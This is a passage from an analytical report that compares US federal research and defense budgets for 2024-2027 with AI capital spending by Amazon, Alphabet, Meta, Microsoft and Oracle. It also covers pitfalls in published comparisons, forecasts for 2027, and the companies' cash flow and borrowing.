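Very little of the increase would go to basic and applied research, the parts of the accounts closest to what a university would call research. They made up 6.9 percent of the accounts in 2024 and would make up 2.4 percent in 2027. The request would cut them by $1.3 billion, or 13 percent, from the 2026 enacted level. The largest cut would be to Army applied research, which would lose about $609 million, or 40 percent of its budget, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). CSIS argues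 that private capital cannot replace public investment in research of this kind, so total growth in the accounts is a poor guide to what is happening to military science.

### Several official totals for the same year

Fiscal 2024 has at least five official totals, from $182.4 billion to $202.3 billion.

| Federal research and development, $ billion | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
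| Budget office data, in the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report | 202.3 actual | 192.2 estimated | 181.4 |
| Budget office data, in the December 2024 edition | 194.6 estimated | 201.9 requested | — |
| Statistics center, including facilities | 199.3 actual | 188.6 preliminary | 153.7 |
| Statistics center, excluding facilities | 182.4 actual | 175.5 preliminary | 136.9 |
| Statistics center, obligations | 194.2 | 194.1 projected | — |

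The top two rows use the budget office's data from two different budgets. When President Biden's budget for 2025 came out in March 2024, Congress had not finished the 2024 appropriations. The budget office therefore estimated the 2024 figure from the temporary funding then in force, as the Congressional Research Service explained in the December 2024 edition. The actual 2024 figure was $7.7 billion higher. The 2025 figure fell from a request of $201.9 billion to an estimate of $192.2 billion.

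These revisions are large enough to reverse a trend. The December 2024 edition shows research funding rising 4 percent from 2024 to 2025, while the 2026 edition shows it falling 5 percent. A series should therefore use the figure for each completed year from the latest edition that covers it.

The 5 percent drop is odd because Congress funded 2025 at roughly 2024 levels. The Congressional Research Service could not determine the cause. The 2024 figure may include emergency supplements or money from earlier years. The 2025 estimate may reflect canceled funds, or money the administration moved from research to other activities within the same accounts. During the government shutdown in late 2025, the Pentagon reportedly used $8.0 billion of its 2025 research money to pay troops. Even a completed year's appropriation can therefore overstate how much went to research.

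The budget office's and the statistics center's totals for 2024 differ by $3.0 billion, including a $2.3 billion difference in their Pentagon figures ($101.3 billion and $99.0 billion, respectively). The gap is too small to matter for most purposes. The budget office's data suit a headline comparison because they come with a breakdown by agency. The statistics center's data are more useful for separating facilities and equipment from research itself, or for tracing how the Pentagon's accounts become a research total.

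### What reconciliation money does to the series

Reconciliation money makes a much bigger difference from 2026 onward. The 2026 request for all federal research was $181.4 billion, including $37.1 billion that the Pentagon was expected to receive from the 2025 reconciliation act. That total was 6 percent below the 2025 estimate. The Congressional Research Service puts the request at $143.4 billion without the reconciliation money, a drop of 25 percent.

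The statistics center's total for the same request, $153.7 billion, appears to exclude the reconciliation money, since the center lists the military research accounts at $141.2 billion, close to the regular request. As a result, the gap between the two official totals grows from $3.0 billion in 2024 to $27.7 billion in 2026. Without the $37.1 billion, the budget office's total is about $10 billion lower than the center's, mainly because its remaining Pentagon figure is $75.8 billion, compared with the center's $88.0 billion.

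By April 2026, the Pentagon planned to put $65.5 billion from the act into its research accounts, compared with $37.1 billion in the request. Most of the difference arises because the request uses a narrower definition of research, which excludes about $21.4 billion planned for late-stage development, software pilots, or Golden Dome operations and procurement. Under that definition, the planned total is $44.1 billion, $7 billion above the request's estimate.

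The defense money in the 2025 act is hard to trace. Regular appropriations acts assign sums to accounts, and an explanatory statement connects them to individual budget lines. The 2025 act assigned money to broad purposes and specific weapons without such a statement, so the amount for research became clear only when the Pentagon published its spending plan.

It is also hard to assign the act's money to a single year. The president signed the act on July 4, 2025, during fiscal 2025, but the Pentagon counts the money in fiscal 2026. Even that may be too early for much of it. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money almost a year after Congress passed the act.

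A rough total for what Congress provided for 2026 is possible even though the official series have only the request:

- Agencies other than the Pentagon had about $100.3 billion for research in 2025. Congress's changes to the four largest of them for 2026 add up to a cut of about $0.3 billion.
- The Pentagon's annual appropriation adds $93.9 billion on the narrower definition, for a total of about $194 billion.
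- The reconciliation money adds another $44 billion, for a total of about $238 billion.

This estimate could be off by several billion dollars, because it assumes that research makes up the same share of each civilian agency's budget as in 2025. It is still a better measure of 2026 than the $181.4 billion request, which assumed deep civilian cuts that Congress rejected. It is safest to show annual appropriations and reconciliation money separately, because a combined line would show a surge in 2026 and could show an equally sudden drop afterward.

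### What Congress enacted for fiscal 2026

Congress finished the defense appropriation on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year. The president had requested $143.2 billion for the military research accounts, slightly less than in 2025. The House passed a bill with $149.7 billion for them, and the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $142.7 billion. The final law provided $148.6 billion, 4 percent more than the request.

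The increase was uneven. The Army's research account grew 17 percent from 2025, to $16.7 billion, while the Space Force's shrank 20 percent, to $14.9 billion. These figures exclude reconciliation money. Including the Pentagon's planned share of it would bring the Space Force's research account to $20.3 billion, above its 2025 level.

Congress provided $8.4 billion for the Office of Science, 2 percent more than in 2025. The president had asked for a 16 percent cut to DOE's research as a whole. The office's computing program grew 8 percent, from $1.04 billion to $1.12 billion.

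The largest reversal was at the National Institutes of Health, which received $47.5 billion, $19.6 billion more than the request. As a forecast, the request was about right for the military accounts but badly wrong for civilian science.

Adding up the enacted amounts for the five largest research agencies overstates federal research spending. The Pentagon's research accounts ($148.6 billion), the National Institutes of Health ($47.5 billion), NASA ($24.4 billion), DOE's selected research accounts ($21.0 billion) and the National Science Foundation ($8.8 billion) total $250.3 billion. This is well above any official research total because it includes late-stage weapons development and much of NASA's cost of operating spacecraft. Only $11.0 billion of NASA's budget counted as research and development in 2025.

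### The 2027 request

For 2027 the administration requested $343.7 billion for the military research accounts, of which $218.8 billion is discretionary and $124.9 billion is mandatory. How large the increase looks depends on what is on each side of the comparison:

| 2027 request compared with 2026 | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations only | 144.9 | 218.8 | 51% |
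| Including reconciliation money in both years | 210.4 | 343.7 | 63% |
| Including it only in 2027 | 144.9 | 343.7 | 137% |

The last row is a mistake, but an easy one to make because news reports often compare a full request with the previous year's regular appropriation. The first two rows are both valid, one for the regular budget and the other for all the money the Pentagon could use.

About $100.5 billion, or about 80 percent, of the mandatory money is in the defense-wide research account, which funds agencies outside the individual services. The Pentagon's budget chief at the time said the mandatory request covered one-time increases and gave the department more flexibility about when to commit the money. That request includes money for drones, Golden Dome and AI.

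Classified programs would receive $58.7 billion in the research accounts, up from $37.2 billion in 2026 with reconciliation money included. The public budget lines therefore can't show the Pentagon's full spending on any one technology.

The Office of Science's budget would fall 15 percent, from $8.4 billion to $7.1 billion. Its computing program would lose only 1 percent of its funding, while biological and environmental research would lose more than half. CGS asked Congress to give the office $9.5 billion instead.

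### Where the 2027 bills stand

Congress had not enacted a defense or energy appropriation for 2027 by December 8, 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill 34 to 27 on June 24, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The bill matches the administration's discretionary request of $1.07 trillion.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own defense bill on November 16. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, gives $203 billion for research, development and testing. That figure is provisional because the bill's text, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), carries a notice that it is a draft in preparation for markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

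The Senate draft's $203 billion for military research is 7 percent less than the discretionary request and 41 percent less than the full request. It is 40 percent more than the annual appropriation for 2026, but 3.5 percent less than the 2026 total including reconciliation money. Whether the draft raises or cuts military research therefore depends on which of these figures it is compared with.

The draft bill totals only $25 million less than the administration's discretionary request. It moves nearly $69 billion of items that the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation into the regular budget, so the committee had to cut other discretionary requests by a similar amount. The committee argues that recurring programs need predictable annual funding, and Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that it sees reliance on reconciliation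 as a threat to Golden Dome in particular. The same concern would apply to any multiyear computing program that depended on one-time money.

A continuing resolution, a temporary law that extends existing funding, funds the government through December 11, 2026. The House cleared it on September 1 by 370 votes to 48 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It holds the Pentagon at roughly its 2026 level, with some exceptions. It does not renew reconciliation money, so the relevant level for the research accounts is about $145 billion a year, not $210 billion. The Pentagon can still use what remains from the 2025 act.

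By late November, few in Congress expected to finish the annual bills before the December deadline. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, as hearing only about another stopgap into February or March. The House Appropriations Committee released a stopgap bill on December 8. The bill includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans' programs (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*), but not for the Pentagon's research accounts or DOE. It would extend most other funding through March 19, 2027 (Williams, 2026, *House Releases Government Funding Bill Through March 19*).

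The Senate was preparing a different package that would combine temporary funding with the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and other legislation. Rosenberg (2026) reported on December 7, in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, that it was unclear whether that package could pass the House or whether Congress would avoid a shutdown. If the House committee's version becomes law, federal research agencies will operate at about their 2026 funding levels for nearly half of fiscal 2027. For now, the best working figures for 2027 are therefore the amounts enacted for 2026, including $8.4 billion for the Office of Science. The requests and the Senate draft belong in separate columns.

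## How to put the two sides on one scale

The five companies' capital investment passed total federal research and development funding in 2024 and was about 2.4 times as large in 2025. It has exceeded the Pentagon's research accounts since at least 2023 but is still smaller than the defense budget.

The arithmetic for one year is a single division. Fitzgerald puts the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $416.4 billion for calendar 2025, and the Congressional Research Service puts federal research funding at $192.2 billion for fiscal 2025:

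$416.4 billion ÷ $192.2 billion = 2.17

Adding Oracle's $35.5 billion raises the ratio to 2.35. Other official totals for federal research in 2025 range from $175.5 billion to $201.9 billion, which would put the five-company ratio between 2.2 and 2.6.

### The ratios from 2023 to 2026

This table shows the five companies' capex divided by each of four federal budgets. The 2026 column uses forecast capex of $800 billion to $830 billion and includes reconciliation money in the federal budgets.

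| Five-company capex divided by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal research | about 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.4–3.5 |
| Military research accounts | about 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.8–3.9 |
| DOE Office of Science | about 20 | 32 | 55 | 95–99 |
| Pentagon budget | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.79–0.82 |

The last row uses the Pentagon's budget because Air & Space Forces Magazine gives it for all four years: $851.7 billion for 2023, $909.6 billion for 2024, $861.9 billion for 2025 and $1,009.1 billion for 2026. Using the full national defense budget, which includes nuclear weapons, would lower the 2025 and 2026 ratios by about 0.04.

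The other three entries for 2023 are estimates. Federal research came to between $184 billion and $194 billion that year. The military accounts probably held $130 billion to $140 billion, if the Pentagon's $86 billion of research obligations made up about the same share of those accounts as in 2024. The Office of Science entry assumes a budget close to that of 2024.

The companies' investment passed the Office of Science's yearly budget long before 2023. Even Oracle, the smallest investor of the five, passed it on its own in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the five companies together invested as much as the office's yearly budget about every three days.

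The companies' capital spending probably also passed the military research accounts before 2023. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart that doesn't name the companies it covers, shows capital spending of $159 billion in 2022, slightly more than the $154 billion it shows for 2023.

Big Tech's combined capital spending passed total federal research funding in 2024, whether or not Oracle is counted. For 2026, Amazon alone expected to spend about $220 billion in cash. That is more than the roughly $194 billion Congress provided for research through annual appropriations, but less than the $238 billion total when reconciliation money is included.

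At their third-quarter pace, the companies would invest $956 billion in a full year, or 95 percent of the Pentagon's 2026 budget.

Reconciliation money greatly affects the 2026 column. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) divides the Pentagon's $1,009.1 billion into $857.6 billion in discretionary funds and $151.5 billion in mandatory funds. Measured against annual appropriations alone, the companies' capex would be 93 to 97 percent of the Pentagon's budget, 5.5 to 5.7 times the military research accounts, and 4.1 to 4.3 times all federal research.

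The choice of budget year also matters because federal research funding jumped in 2026. The four largest companies' third-quarter investment exceeded the 2024 research budget but was about 88 percent of the estimated total for fiscal 2026.

### Which way each mismatch pushes the ratio

Fiscal 2025 began three months before calendar 2025. When capex is growing, the later twelve months have the larger total, so dividing a calendar year by a fiscal year makes the ratio too high. If capex grows at a yearly rate g, moving its twelve months back by one quarter divides the total by:

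(1 + g)^(1/4)

The five companies' investment grew 73 percent in 2025, so the divisor is about 1.15, which lowers the 2025 ratio from 2.35 to about 2.05.

The actual quarterly figures for 2026 give a similar correction. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four largest companies invested about $128 billion in the last quarter of 2025. They invested $515 billion in the next three quarters, which brings the total for fiscal 2026 to $643 billion. The midpoint of their guidance for calendar 2026 is $730 billion, about 14 percent more.

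Comparing capex with budget authority can understate the ratio, because agencies may take years to spend what Congress provides. The effect is small when budgets are flat, because spending from earlier years' authority roughly offsets the delay. It is larger in 2026, because about $65.5 billion of the $210.4 billion in the military research accounts came from the reconciliation act. After almost a year, the Pentagon had committed only half of the act's defense money overall. If the same was true of the research money, the accounts had about $178 billion in use, and the ratio was 4.5 to 4.7 instead of 3.8 to 3.9.

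Measuring the companies by what they promise to pay would raise the ratio much further. Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Liverance in *Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, and Amazon Are About to Spend*. Meta's capex that quarter was about $20 billion.

Finance leases have a smaller effect. Removing Microsoft's leases lowers the five-company ratio for 2025 from 2.35 to 2.2.

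The companies' capex covers the whole world, which makes the ratio too high as a measure of investment in the United States. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* lists Alphabet projects worth $15 billion in India, roughly $6 billion in Germany and $40 billion in Texas. These commitments cover several years and only some of Alphabet's projects, so they aren't enough to work out how much of a year's capex stays in the United States.

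In 2024, the five companies' US capex exceeded federal research only if at least 77 percent of their worldwide capex was in the United States, or about 87 percent after correcting for the fiscal year. In 2025, those thresholds were 43 and 49 percent. Worldwide capex therefore exceeded federal research in 2024, but US capex may not have. In 2025, US capex was higher than federal research even if half the money went abroad.

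The largest distortion may come from how long the companies' purchases last. A server bought in 2025 may still be running in 2030, while federal budgets pay mostly for people and projects that need new money every year. Of the $855.7 billion authorized for the Pentagon in 2026, 57 percent was for military personnel, operations and maintenance, according to the Congressional Research Service. A year of rapidly growing purchases therefore looks large beside a year of running costs.

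Spreading each purchase over its useful life gives a rough correction. Alphabet reported that about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent went to data centers. Suppose that all the companies in Vanguard's chart had the same split from 2020 on, and that data centers last 25 years. The chart's figures for 2020 to 2025 add up to $1,198 billion, so the cost for 2025 would be:

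- Servers and networking: 65% × $1,198 billion ÷ 6 = $130 billion
- Data centers: 35% × $1,198 billion ÷ 25 = $17 billion

By this measure, the companies' total of $147 billion is about three-quarters of federal research funding in 2025. The estimate is crude, partly because it counts a full year's cost for equipment that arrived in December. It also leaves out the companies' spending on salaries and electricity, which a research budget includes.

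### Two closer matches

Federal spending on research facilities and major equipment is more comparable to capex than the whole research budget is. The budget office's definition of facilities includes land and supporting infrastructure, such as a sewer line at a remote site. Its definition of equipment covers programs of $1 million or more for items such as research ships and DNA sequencers. This excludes smaller purchases, so the federal figures here are somewhat low.

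| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research facilities and equipment, $ billion | 16.9 | 13.1 | 16.8 proposed |
| Five-company capex divided by that amount | 15.5 | 34 | 48–50 |

The ratio more than doubled in 2025, partly because the federal amount fell by 22 percent. About half of that year's federal money was for defense. General science, the category that includes the National Science Foundation and the Office of Science, had $1.4 billion for facilities and equipment in 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The companies invested about 330 times as much. For a federal program that would build its own data centers, this comparison is more relevant than one with the whole research budget.

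Comparing company research expense with federal research gives a much smaller gap. Aka (2025) made this comparison in *Tip of the Iceberg*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Aka puts the 2024 research expense of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $227 billion and the federal research budget at $172 billion, a ratio of 1.3. This group includes Apple but not Oracle.

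The federal figure is for 2023, a year earlier than the companies' figure, and comes from a different statistical series than the budget totals used here. Federal funding for 2024 was $182.4 billion without facilities, which lowers the ratio to 1.2. With facilities it was $202.3 billion, which gives 1.1. The figure without facilities is the better match, because company research expense doesn't include the purchase price of a new building.

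Amazon's figure is a bigger problem because Amazon doesn't report research separately. The usual substitute, "technology and infrastructure," combines research with the cost of servers, data center depreciation and operations. Aka advises treating it as an upper bound. If about $45 billion of Amazon's 2024 figure was for something other than research, the five companies only matched the federal government's $182.4 billion.

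That is plausible given that Amazon's 2025 figure was more than $108 billion. A press release on PRLog (2026) gives that figure, along with $61 billion for Alphabet and more than $31 billion each for Meta and Microsoft. Together the four companies reported at least $231 billion, or 1.3 times federal research without facilities. Without Amazon, the minimum is $123 billion, or 0.7 times. The true ratios could be higher because the amounts for Meta and Microsoft are minimums.

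Aka also describes the $227 billion as more than the federal government's non-defense research budget, which was $93.7 billion in 2024. By that measure, the companies spent 2.4 times as much. Both claims may be true, but only the comparison with the full research budget supports saying that the companies outspend the federal government on research, and even that depends on how much of Amazon's figure is really research. The companies' lead in spending on facilities and equipment is far too large for adjustments of this kind to eliminate.

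### Where published comparisons go wrong

In June 2026, Tarek Robbiati, the finance chief of the data storage company Everpure, told a conference that hyperscalers would spend about $3 trillion over the next three years, which he called "2 times the defense budget." Liverance put the claim in a headline, though the article mentions that it compares three years of spending with one year of the defense budget.

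The multiple of two also depends on using the 2027 request of $1.45 trillion. The $3 trillion is 2.1 times that request but about three times the 2026 budget of $1.01 trillion. An average of $1 trillion a year would roughly equal the 2026 budget and be 69 percent of the 2027 request. The headline also attributes the spending to Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon, but in the article, the $3 trillion covers hyperscalers as a whole.

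Other comparisons match one year of capital spending with one year of defense spending, but they use different defense budgets. R&D World's *The AI Capex Arms Race, 2026* uses $838.7 billion, the total of the annual defense appropriations act. Silicon Canals repeats the investment firm Apollo's comparison, which uses projected defense spending of $917 billion. Apollo's figure probably measures payments, not budget authority, but Silicon Canals doesn't define it. The next table divides the same $815 billion, the midpoint of the five companies' 2026 forecast, by each of these budgets and three others.

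| Defense figure, $ billion | What it covers | $815 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 838.7 | Annual defense appropriations act for 2026 | 97% |
| 917 | Apollo's projection of defense spending | 89% |
| 1,009 | Pentagon budget for 2026, with reconciliation money | 81% |
| about 1,055 | All national defense for 2026 | 77% |
| 1,450 | Pentagon request for 2027 | 56% |

These percentages differ only in the defense budget used, so a reader who saw them in separate articles might wrongly conclude that company spending had changed. The published percentages also differ in which companies they cover. R&D World puts capex at 58 to 62 percent of the defense appropriation, using guidance from only Amazon, Alphabet and Meta because Microsoft had given no full-year figure. Apollo got about 70 percent by dividing $646 billion for all five companies by its larger defense figure. Both comparisons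 date from February 2026, before the companies raised their forecasts.

At the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that capex of up to $828 billion was approaching the roughly $1 trillion the country was spending on defense "this fiscal year." Fiscal 2027 had already begun, but the $1 trillion matches the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2026.

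The $828 billion total uses the top of each company's range where there is one. It includes SpaceX, at up to $88 billion, and leaves out Oracle. SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, so some of its capex may have little to do with data centers. Replacing SpaceX with Oracle gives $820 billion to $832 billion, nearly the same total, because the two companies' capex happens to be similar.

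The same article compares the companies' yearly spending with the market value of ExxonMobil. Market value is what investors would pay for the whole company at one moment, so it doesn't measure what ExxonMobil spends or earns in a year.

Capex as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) shows how large the spending is, but not how much it contributes to GDP. Apollo, for example, describes $646 billion as roughly 2 percent of US GDP. GDP counts domestic output, and Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) points out that the calculation subtracts spending on imported goods. The companies' contribution to GDP is therefore smaller than their capex to the extent that they import chips and other equipment.

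Even reference tables can mix definitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the Pentagon's base budget as $850.1 billion for 2025 and $1,009.1 billion for 2026, an apparent increase of 19 percent. But the 2026 figure includes reconciliation money, and the Pentagon's discretionary budget rose only 1 percent, from $848.3 billion to $857.6 billion.

The company figures have similar problems. The text accompanying Vanguard's chart describes $777 billion for 2026 as actual spending, although the companies' accounts for the year are not complete. The Next Web reported that Oracle exceeded its guidance by $5.7 billion, but that figure is the difference between gross capex and a forecast of net cash outlay.

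### A checklist for headlines

- Count the years on each side. A total for several years needs either the same number of budget years beside it or a yearly average.
- Find the list of companies. Apple, Oracle and SpaceX each appear in some totals and not in others.
- Check whether each number is actual spending, a forecast or a budget request. For a forecast, see whether the headline uses the top of the range.
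- Look up what the federal total covers, especially whether it includes reconciliation money, late-stage weapons development or nuclear weapons.
- Match the kind of spending to the claim. Capex belongs beside facilities and equipment if the claim is about building capacity, while research expense is the better figure for a claim about research.
- Recalculate the ratio with another reasonable budget figure. "More than all federal research" holds for 2025 with every official total, but "nearly the whole defense budget" in 2026 depends on which defense budget the writer chose.

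## How to judge where company spending goes after 2026

The five companies will probably invest $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion in 2027, up from $800 billion to $830 billion in 2026. A federal program that Congress approved now would compete with this later spending. The forecast could be badly wrong, but even if company investment fell by a third, it would still be roughly twice federal research funding.

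### What the companies say about 2027

The companies have mostly described their 2027 plans without giving figures. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" than its $220 billion for 2026, and Alphabet as expecting its capex to "increase significantly." He thinks the four largest companies will probably invest a combined $1 trillion in 2027, about 37 percent more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance.

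Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet's capex is "expected" to reach $300 billion in 2027 but doesn't say who expects it. Alphabet's finance chief said that more details on capex would come in the fourth quarter. The $300 billion figure is consistent with Alphabet's wording, but it shouldn't be listed as company guidance.

Microsoft forecasts capital spending of more than $50 billion for October to December 2026 and faster growth from January to June 2027, according to TMTPost's *Microsoft CFO Expects Capital Spending to Accelerate*. Some of that growth is spending delayed from 2026. Microsoft also expects positive free cash flow for its fiscal year ending in June 2027, though it may seek more financing.

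### What analysts forecast, and for which companies

Goldman Sachs forecasts that the five companies' capital spending will reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, up 54 percent, as Sina Finance (2026) reported in September. The Wall Street consensus at the time was $1.1 trillion, according to East Money's *Goldman Expects Hyperscaler AI Capital Spending to Grow More Than 50%* (2026).

The research firm TrendForce forecasts a higher total, more than $1.5 trillion, but for nine companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists them as the five US companies and four Chinese ones: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Dividing $1.5 trillion by the US research budget would count the Chinese companies' investment as part of American Big Tech's.

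| Forecast for 2027 | Made in | Companies covered | Total | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street consensus | June 2026 | Large US hyperscalers | $920 billion | 22% |
| Goldman Sachs, main case | June 2026 | Large US hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | 45% |
| Goldman Sachs, high case | June 2026 | Large US hyperscalers | $1.4 trillion | 89% |
| Wall Street consensus | September 2026 | The five | $1.1 trillion | about 38% |
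| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | The five | $1.2 trillion | 54% |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | The five and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| Fitzgerald | October 2026 | The five without Oracle | about $1 trillion | about 37% |

TrendForce puts the nine companies' 2026 capex at $957 billion. If the five US companies account for $800 billion to $830 billion of that, the Chinese companies account for $127 billion to $157 billion. Growth of 60 percent would raise the US companies' capex to about $1.3 trillion, not far above Goldman's forecast.

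As in 2026, higher component prices account for part of the growth TrendForce expects, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

Analysts expect much slower growth further ahead. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a consensus of $5.3 trillion of further capex by 2030 for the five companies, after $1.1 trillion in the previous five years. If the $5.3 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, subtracting about $0.8 trillion for 2026 and $1.1 trillion for 2027 leaves $3.4 trillion for the last three years, or just over $1.1 trillion a year. The consensus therefore implies almost level spending after 2027.

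### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts made a year ahead have been too low. In October 2025, analysts expected Meta to spend $97 billion in 2026, according to *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). The article calls this figure "expenses," but Meta's costs were already $30.7 billion in a single quarter, a rate of about $123 billion a year, so the forecast must be for capex. The midpoint of Meta's latest guidance is $140 billion, 44 percent above that forecast.

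The error for the whole group was smaller. The companies' early plans for 2026 totaled $690 billion, and the likely result is 16 to 20 percent higher. If the September consensus for 2027 is too low by the same proportion, the five companies will invest about $1.3 trillion.

Forecasts for 2027 have also risen quickly. Long (2026), in *AI's Ammunition Is Far from Exhausted*, put the consensus at $920 billion in June, and by September it had risen about 20 percent. In July, FactSet reported estimates of just over $900 billion for fiscal 2028, less than the September consensus for 2027, partly because FactSet's estimates cover only cash spending.

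Recent forecasts for a single quarter have instead been too high. Alphabet's third-quarter capex of $51.4 billion was below the $55.1 billion analysts expected, according to Phoenix News' *Alphabet Earnings* (2026), and Microsoft's was below its own forecast.

All these forecasts were made during a boom, so they are little evidence of how well analysts would predict a downturn. S&P Global finds that investment cycles typically turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Companies then cut back for a time, and extending a growth rate can't predict when that will happen.

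### When spending exceeds the cash coming in

Epoch AI compared the five companies' cash capex with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. It fitted trends to the period from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent, so the ratio between them after t years is:

capex ÷ operating cash flow = starting ratio × (1.70 ÷ 1.23)^t

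The ratio of capital spending to operating cash flow rises about 38 percent a year. At that rate, companies that invest half of their operating cash flow would be investing all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI's trend lines for capital spending and operating cash flow cross around the third quarter of 2026, when the companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero. Starting the cash flow trend at different dates puts the crossing anywhere from roughly the second quarter to the fourth. Adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter.

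| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow reported by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Already negative by July |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative in the third quarter |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative in the second and third quarters |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

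Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trends implied. Alphabet's was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter and negative $9.1 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure would have been negative even without a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine. Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). One slightly negative quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change at Meta, although Meta (2026) also reported that its operating margin had fallen from 40 percent to 20 percent in a year.

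Amazon's widely quoted free cash flow figure of negative $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026) covers the twelve months to September, so it shouldn't be added to the other companies' quarterly figures.

Over those twelve months, the four largest companies still had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. But this total had fallen by $88 billion in one quarter. Another fall of that size would make it negative by the end of 2026, though Amazon usually collects a lot of cash in the holiday season.

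### How much the companies would need to borrow

Negative free cash flow doesn't force a company to stop investing. It can draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and all five companies remain profitable. The amount they would need in 2027 can be estimated for the four largest:

- In the year to September 2026 they invested about $643 billion and had $62 billion of free cash flow. Their operations therefore generated at most $705 billion. The true figure is lower, because the $643 billion includes finance leases that took little cash.
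- Growth of 23 percent a year would raise the $705 billion to about $913 billion in calendar 2027.
- Capex growth of 54 percent from the $730 billion midpoint of their 2026 guidance would take their investment to $1,124 billion.
- The shortfall would be at least $211 billion.

Leases could cover some of the shortfall, but it is still large compared with what the companies have borrowed so far. FactSet found that new debt rose from 9 percent of the five companies' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32 percent in the year to mid-2026, when they took on roughly $157 billion of new debt against capex of about $490 billion.

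If their capex stayed at $730 billion, the four companies could pay for all of it from operating cash flow, as long as that cash flow kept growing at close to its recent rate. Lenders could therefore stop capex from growing by refusing to finance the increase, but this alone wouldn't force these four to cut spending below its 2026 level. Oracle would be more exposed because it depends much more on borrowing.

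Goldman's high case of $1.4 trillion is partly an estimate of how much the companies can finance. According to Long, it accounts for the cash they can generate and how much the market for highly rated corporate debt can absorb. Goldman's main forecast is well below that limit, but the estimate dates from June, before technology shares fell in the autumn.

### What could slow spending

Borrowing is already becoming harder for some companies. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above speculative grade, citing rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Investors' orders for a recent $25 billion Amazon bond were 2.5 times the amount for sale, down from 3.2 times for an issue in March. FactSet still considers downgrades of the other four unlikely in the near term because their debts are small relative to their earnings.

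The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The warning matters more if it leads lenders to demand higher interest or hold less AI debt, since it doesn't itself restrict what the companies can borrow.

The fall in share prices makes it harder for companies to pay for construction by selling stock. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion this way in June. It sold another $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, along with $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Its shares then fell 12.64 percent in one day (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). After a fall of that size, a company has to sell about 14 percent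 more shares to raise the same amount.

The decline went well beyond Alphabet. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Amazon's shares also fell 7 percent after its results, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Amazon nevertheless kept its spending forecast. Falling share prices are a stronger reason to expect slower spending growth in 2027 than to expect cuts to projects under construction.

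Late deliveries mostly move spending from one year to another. Microsoft's delayed contracts for outside capacity now fall in the first half of 2027, according to JRJ's *Microsoft Cuts 2026 Capital Spending Forecast to $170 Billion* (2026), so they should add to that year's total. A lasting shortage of power or chips would instead limit how much the companies could install in any year.

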